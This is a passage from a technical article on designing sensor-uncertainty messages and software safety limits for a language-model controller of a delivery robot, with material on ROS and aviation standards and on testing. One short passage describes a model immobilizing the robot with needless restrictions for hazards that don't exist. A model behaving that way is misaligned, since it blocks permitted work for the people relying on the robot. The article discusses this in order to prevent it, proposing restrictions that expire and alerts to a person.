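It therefore makes sense for the software to calculate the chance that a person is present and remove every action for which that chance is over the limit. At 16.5%, the software removes "full speed", and the model chooses among the remaining actions, which are slowing down, looking again, asking and stopping. The model can add restrictions, such as a lower speed near the sofa, but only a person can relax the limit. A misreading by the model can then make the robot slower or less helpful, but the software still blocks forbidden actions.

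The software also has to enforce the limit between the model's decisions. UNCAP took about 1.5 seconds per decision, and a robot moving at one metre per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. If a person steps into the doorway between decisions, the robot should slow down as soon as the detectors report it. The model can work out what to do next while the robot slows.

A model could still immobilize the robot by adding restrictions for hazards that don't exist. Each restriction should therefore expire after a set time unless the model renews it with a reason, and repeated renewals should alert a person. This whole arrangement hasn't been tested in any of the systems above, so it's unknown how often current models would add useful restrictions and how often they would add needless ones.

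## What the message should contain and how to test it

Even when software blocks the most dangerous actions, the language model still chooses among the rest based on the observation message. Programs exchanged uncertain sensor data long before language models read it, and engineers wrote standards that solve parts of the problem.

### What existing standards keep apart

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is software that passes data between a robot's sensors and its other programs. The ROS *Imu* message carries readings from motion sensors, with a covariance matrix for each quantity. A matrix of zeros means the error is unknown, and −1 in the first position means the sensor doesn't estimate that quantity. A program can still use a reading of unknown accuracy if it assumes a cautious error, but it has to ignore a quantity the sensor never estimated. A language model could easily mistake a matrix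 of zeros for a perfect measurement, so a message to the model should use the word "unknown".

ROS's *sensor_msgs* documentation describes a satellite position message that labels its covariance as unknown, approximated, known only along the diagonal, or fully known. The label distinguishes measured errors from rough estimates.

Many range sensors used to report their maximum range both when an object was that far away and when they detected nothing. Open Robotics' standard *Informational Distance Measurements* sets separate codes for an object too close to measure (−Inf), nothing detected in range (+Inf) and an invalid reading (NaN, "not a number"). At a doorway, these could mean a person right in front of the sensor, a clear path and a broken sensor. But the codes help only programs that check for them. A program that rejects readings below the minimum or above the maximum will accept NaN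 as valid, because both comparisons are false for NaN.

ROS's object-detection messages express uncertainty less precisely. *ObjectHypothesis* defines a score as "the probability or confidence value", so 0.6 could be either. In *Detection3D*, any class missing from a detection's list counts as having a score of 0, so wheelchairs are ruled out if the detector was never trained to recognise them.

Aviation has the most complete system. Aircraft broadcast their positions to air traffic control and to each other, along with four measures of quality. US federal regulations define these measures in *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* (eCFR), and the FAA's *AC 20-165B* (2015) explains them in more detail.

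| Measure | Meaning | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (NACp) | Distance within which the reported position is correct 95% of the time | Under 92.6 m |
| Containment radius (NIC) | Radius of a larger circle around the reported position | Under 370.4 m |
| Source integrity (SIL) | Chance that the aircraft is outside that circle without any warning, if its own equipment works | At most 1 in 10 million, per hour or per sample |
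| Design assurance (SDA) | Chance that an equipment fault makes the aircraft send false information | At most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

A receiver can't work out the containment radius from the accuracy, because the accuracy figure applies only when nothing has failed, while the containment radius must also allow for faulty satellite signals. If the errors were Gaussian and 95% of them were under 92.6 metres, only one in 10 million would exceed 215 metres, but that calculation leaves out the faults. The same distinction applies to a robot's tracker, because the standard deviation of a person's position doesn't cover the chance of a wrong match.

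The design assurance value exists because the people who install the equipment don't know how others will use the data, so they can't judge how dangerous a false position would be. Someone who builds a detector for a language-model controller has a similar problem, because users can give the controller almost any task.

The FAA also planned to check the broadcasts against radar and other independent measurements, with three possible results: "valid", "invalid" and "unknown". Without "unknown", software would have to record a check it couldn't perform as a pass or a failure.

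### One doorway in three messages

Suppose the camera detector reports a person in the doorway, and the lidar detector has a clear view and reports nobody. A bare object list could look like this:

```
Objects: doorway 1, trolley, person in doorway 1
```

A list with raw scores adds numbers:

```
doorway 1: 0.97; trolley: 0.88; person in doorway 1: 0.58
```

The next version is a proposal, which nobody appears to have tested as a whole:

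```
Planned path: through doorway 1 at full speed.
Person in doorway 1: 16%. No person: 84%.
  Already includes both sensors and how often people stand here.
  Camera, 0.1 s old, whole doorway visible: person.
  Lidar, 0.2 s old, whole doorway visible: no person.
  Conflict: yes. These sensors disagree on about 15% of passes.
Sensor self-checks: camera passed, lidar passed.
Not observed: corridor beyond the doorway.
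Effect on path: above the 0.5% limit, so full speed is unavailable.
  Available: slow down, look again, ask, stop.
```

A sensible controller would slow down after reading any of these messages. The choice of message matters more when the trolley hides the doorway from both sensors. The two short lists would then contain only the doorway and the trolley, and the controller might drive on. The full message would read "Person in doorway 1: 10%. Camera and lidar: view blocked by trolley."

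| Field | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Calibrated probability of both outcomes | The controller takes a raw score for a probability, or changes its answer when it reads only one outcome |
| What the probability includes | The controller counts the prior or a report twice |
| What the sensors could see | The controller takes a blocked view for an empty doorway |
| Age of each reading | The controller relies on an old all-clear |
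| Source and self-check | The controller trusts a frozen camera image |
| Conflict | A fused value hides a faulty sensor |
| Effect on the path | The controller guesses how bad a mistake would be |

If the robot could pass beside the person, the message would also need the clearance probability and the position errors behind it.

In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan (2026) distinguishes three ways a robot's information can be incomplete: objects can be hidden, objects can be of a kind the robot doesn't know, and sensors can degrade or disagree. The proposed message covers hidden areas and sensor problems but not unknown kinds of object. A line such as "Camera recognises people, trolleys and doors only" would fill this gap, and the lidar could report an "unidentified obstacle" when an unlabelled object blocks its beams.

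### What the extra fields cost

The full message takes roughly 150 tokens, more than ten times as many as the bare list. This hardly matters for one doorway, but 30 such entries would add 4,500 tokens to every decision. Irrelevant entries may also do harm. In the simulated driving tests by Bhatt and colleagues, the planning model's average confidence in its decisions was 0.44 when it received reports from every car and 0.78 when it received only those from relevant cars, although confidence in the detected objects was 0.71 in both cases. The driving score barely changed, so the practical harm was small in that test.

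Software can save space by writing full entries only for things that could change the next action. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a way to find them by adding one imaginary object to the scene, working out where it would change the planner's action, and directing the perception system to check those places. An imaginary person in the doorway would change the robot's speed, while one behind the robot probably wouldn't. This test is easiest with a fixed rule such as the 0.5% limit, because a language model's action could also change for reasons unrelated to the imaginary person.

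Delay can make a correct message wrong by the time the robot acts on it. The aircraft rule allows at most 2 seconds between measuring a position and sending it, and the equipment must extrapolate to correct for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds. A robot's software can extrapolate probabilities in the same way. Suppose both detectors have just reported nobody, which leaves a 0.26% chance of a person. If the model takes 1.5 seconds to reply and people come and go as in the earlier example, the chance will have risen to 1.6% by the time the reply arrives, three times the limit. The message should give 1.6%, and the software should check again before it carries out the reply.

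Even the 0.26% is uncertain. If engineers measured each detector's miss rate on 100 passes with a person, the 95% range for this figure runs from about 0.13% to 0.53%, even if every other number is exact. The average over that range is still only 0.28%, so full speed still has the lower expected loss. But a designer who wants a safety margin should compare the upper end with the limit, which would make the robot slow down. Rounding to whole percentages would make matters worse by turning both 0.1% and 0.4% into 0%.

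Aviation regulators limit claims of this kind. Transport Canada's *Certification of Automatic Dependent Surveillance Broadcast (ADS-B)* (2026) warns that some satellite receivers report error bounds well below 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) that may not hold. The calculation leaves out errors that matter at that scale, so unless the receiver already allows for them, the broadcasting equipment has to cap the integrity it reports. If a GPS receiver doesn't comply with the standards at all, the installer has to set its source integrity level to 0, the code for "unknown" or worse than one in 1,000. A robot's software could similarly write "below 1%" when its test records can't support a smaller number.

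Stating why a probability is uncertain would also help. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) look up similar labelled cases to estimate how likely it is that a vision-language model picked the right object. Their software distinguishes between the model often being wrong in similar cases and there being few similar cases. A controller might sensibly ask a person in both situations, but only the second suggests that the robot has left the conditions in which engineers tested it.

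All these statements of doubt could make a robot stop too often. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes a driving system in which a low detector score prompts further reasoning but doesn't directly change the plan. The delivery robot doesn't need to know whether the object beside the doorway is a trolley or a cart if both leave the same room to pass. The "effect on path" line should reduce needless stops by showing which doubts matter. However, a controller may then act on that line alone, which would make most of the other fields useless.

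### What published comparisons show

No published study appears to have removed only the uncertainty field from the prompt of a robot or vehicle planner and measured the effect. Several studies have changed other parts of the scene description.

- **Format:** In *LookPlanGraph* (2025), a robot planner succeeded less often when the scene description was in JSON, a structured data format, than when it was in plain language. JSON also used 30% more tokens. Including every known object improved performance but doubled the token cost.
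- **Cleaning up the text:** *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) asked questions about recorded drives. Replacing raw perception text with a processed summary raised exact answers from 47.6% to 55.8% and cut the hallucination rate from 42.8% to 18.6%.
- **Adding a scene graph:** *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning* (2025) gave a planner camera images with and without a structured list of objects. Similarity to the reference plan was 0.170 with the list and 0.164 without.
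- **Removing the description:** In *Less is More* (2025), a driving model that learned from recorded driving did about equally well when its scene description was empty.

The summary in the driving questions had by far the largest effect, which supports letting software process detections before the model reads them. But the summary removed noise without indicating how much doubt remained. The two small effects are weak evidence against a detailed message, because the similarity score penalises correct plans that use different words, and each of the driving model's descriptions covered a whole scene and so couldn't reflect a sudden danger.

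*Reliability-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Sobczak, Kelesoglu and Domańska, 2026), the earlier comparison of uncertain scenes, provides the evidence closest to the proposal, but the comparison changed both the information and the method for using it. On a real Fetch robot, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did no better with their perception software than without it unless the model also had explicit uncertainty reasoning, so more information about the scene was evidently not enough.

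### Testing one field at a time

A designer can begin with a text-only test, in which the controller reads a message and picks an action. The designer changes one field of the message and keeps the scene, the available actions and every other field the same. When testing other fields, the designer has to remove the "effect on path" line, because it would give away the answer. The designer also has to turn off the software limit, or the controller could never choose full speed.

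Changing the probability by itself can produce a message that contradicts itself, such as a 94% chance of a person after the same conflicting reports. It is better to imagine doorways that are more or less busy. With the camera reporting a person and the lidar detector reporting nobody, the correct probabilities are:

| Passes with a person | Chance of a person now | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|
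| 0.2% | 0.4% | Full speed |
| 1% | 1.8% | Slow down |
| 10% | 16% | Slow down |
| 50% | 64% | Slow down |

The share of cautious replies should never fall as the stated danger rises. The same check works for other message fields. For example, a ten-second-old all-clear should never make a controller bolder than a fresh one. Small drops can occur by chance. With 81 trials at each of two levels and a true rate of 60% at both, the observed rates can easily differ by up to 15 percentage points. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never goes down, can help distinguish chance drops from real ones. If a curve that is free to fall fits clearly better, the controller probably does become bolder somewhere as the danger rises.

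A controller that always stops would also pass this check, so the test has to count missed stops, where the robot continues at full speed although the chance of a person is above the limit, separately from needless stops below it. Suppose two controllers each get 90 of 100 scenes right, but one misses ten necessary stops and the other makes ten needless ones. In the doorway example, each missed stop at a 16.5% chance of a person adds 32 units to the expected loss, while a needless stop adds at most 1.

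Several versions of the probability field can show what the controller does with it:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Correct probability | Whether the field improves decisions |
| No probability | What the controller does without it |
| Neutral text of the same length | Whether extra text alone changes the decision |
| Probability from another scene | How much harm a wrong number does |
| Raw detector score | Whether calibration matters |

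A controller that follows a wrong number may have read the message correctly, since it may have no way to tell that the number is wrong. This result shows how much the designer has to rely on calibration and on limits outside the model. The test should measure whether decisions improve, as the paired gain does, rather than whether the controller follows the field.

The test should also use several wordings, vary the order of the fields and actions, and cover more than one model. Using identical messages, Bhatt and colleagues measured driving scores of 80.3% for GPT-4.1, 74.5% for GPT-5 and 64.7% for GPT-4o mini. A newer model therefore needs its own test, even if the message format stays the same.

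### How many trials

Suppose a controller slows down in 60% of scenes without the conflict field, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 80% with it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of trials for each version is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81.

The 0.7 is the average of the two rates. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 356 trials per version.

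Running both versions on the same scenes can reduce this number. If the field only changes replies from bold to cautious, never the reverse, about 37 scenes are enough. If the two replies to each scene are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and the test needs about 84 scenes.

These numbers assume independent trials, so asking about the same scene 81 times is not enough. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives a formula for dependent reports that also works for repeated trials. By this formula, k replies with a correlation of ρ count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent replies. Ten replies about one scene with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.8.

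With 81 trials per version, testing one field with three wordings and four models takes 1,944 replies, and testing seven fields takes 13,608. Collecting that many is manageable in text but not on a physical robot. Testing all seven fields also involves 84 comparisons, and about four of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if no field had any effect. The designer should choose the most important comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result on new scenes.

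Measuring missed stops takes far more trials because a good controller rarely misses one. If a controller misses none in 81 scenes that require caution, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the designer needs about 600 such scenes without a miss. The designer can then test the most promising versions in simulation, where delays and repeated decisions also matter, and afterwards on a real robot with a soft dummy in the doorway.
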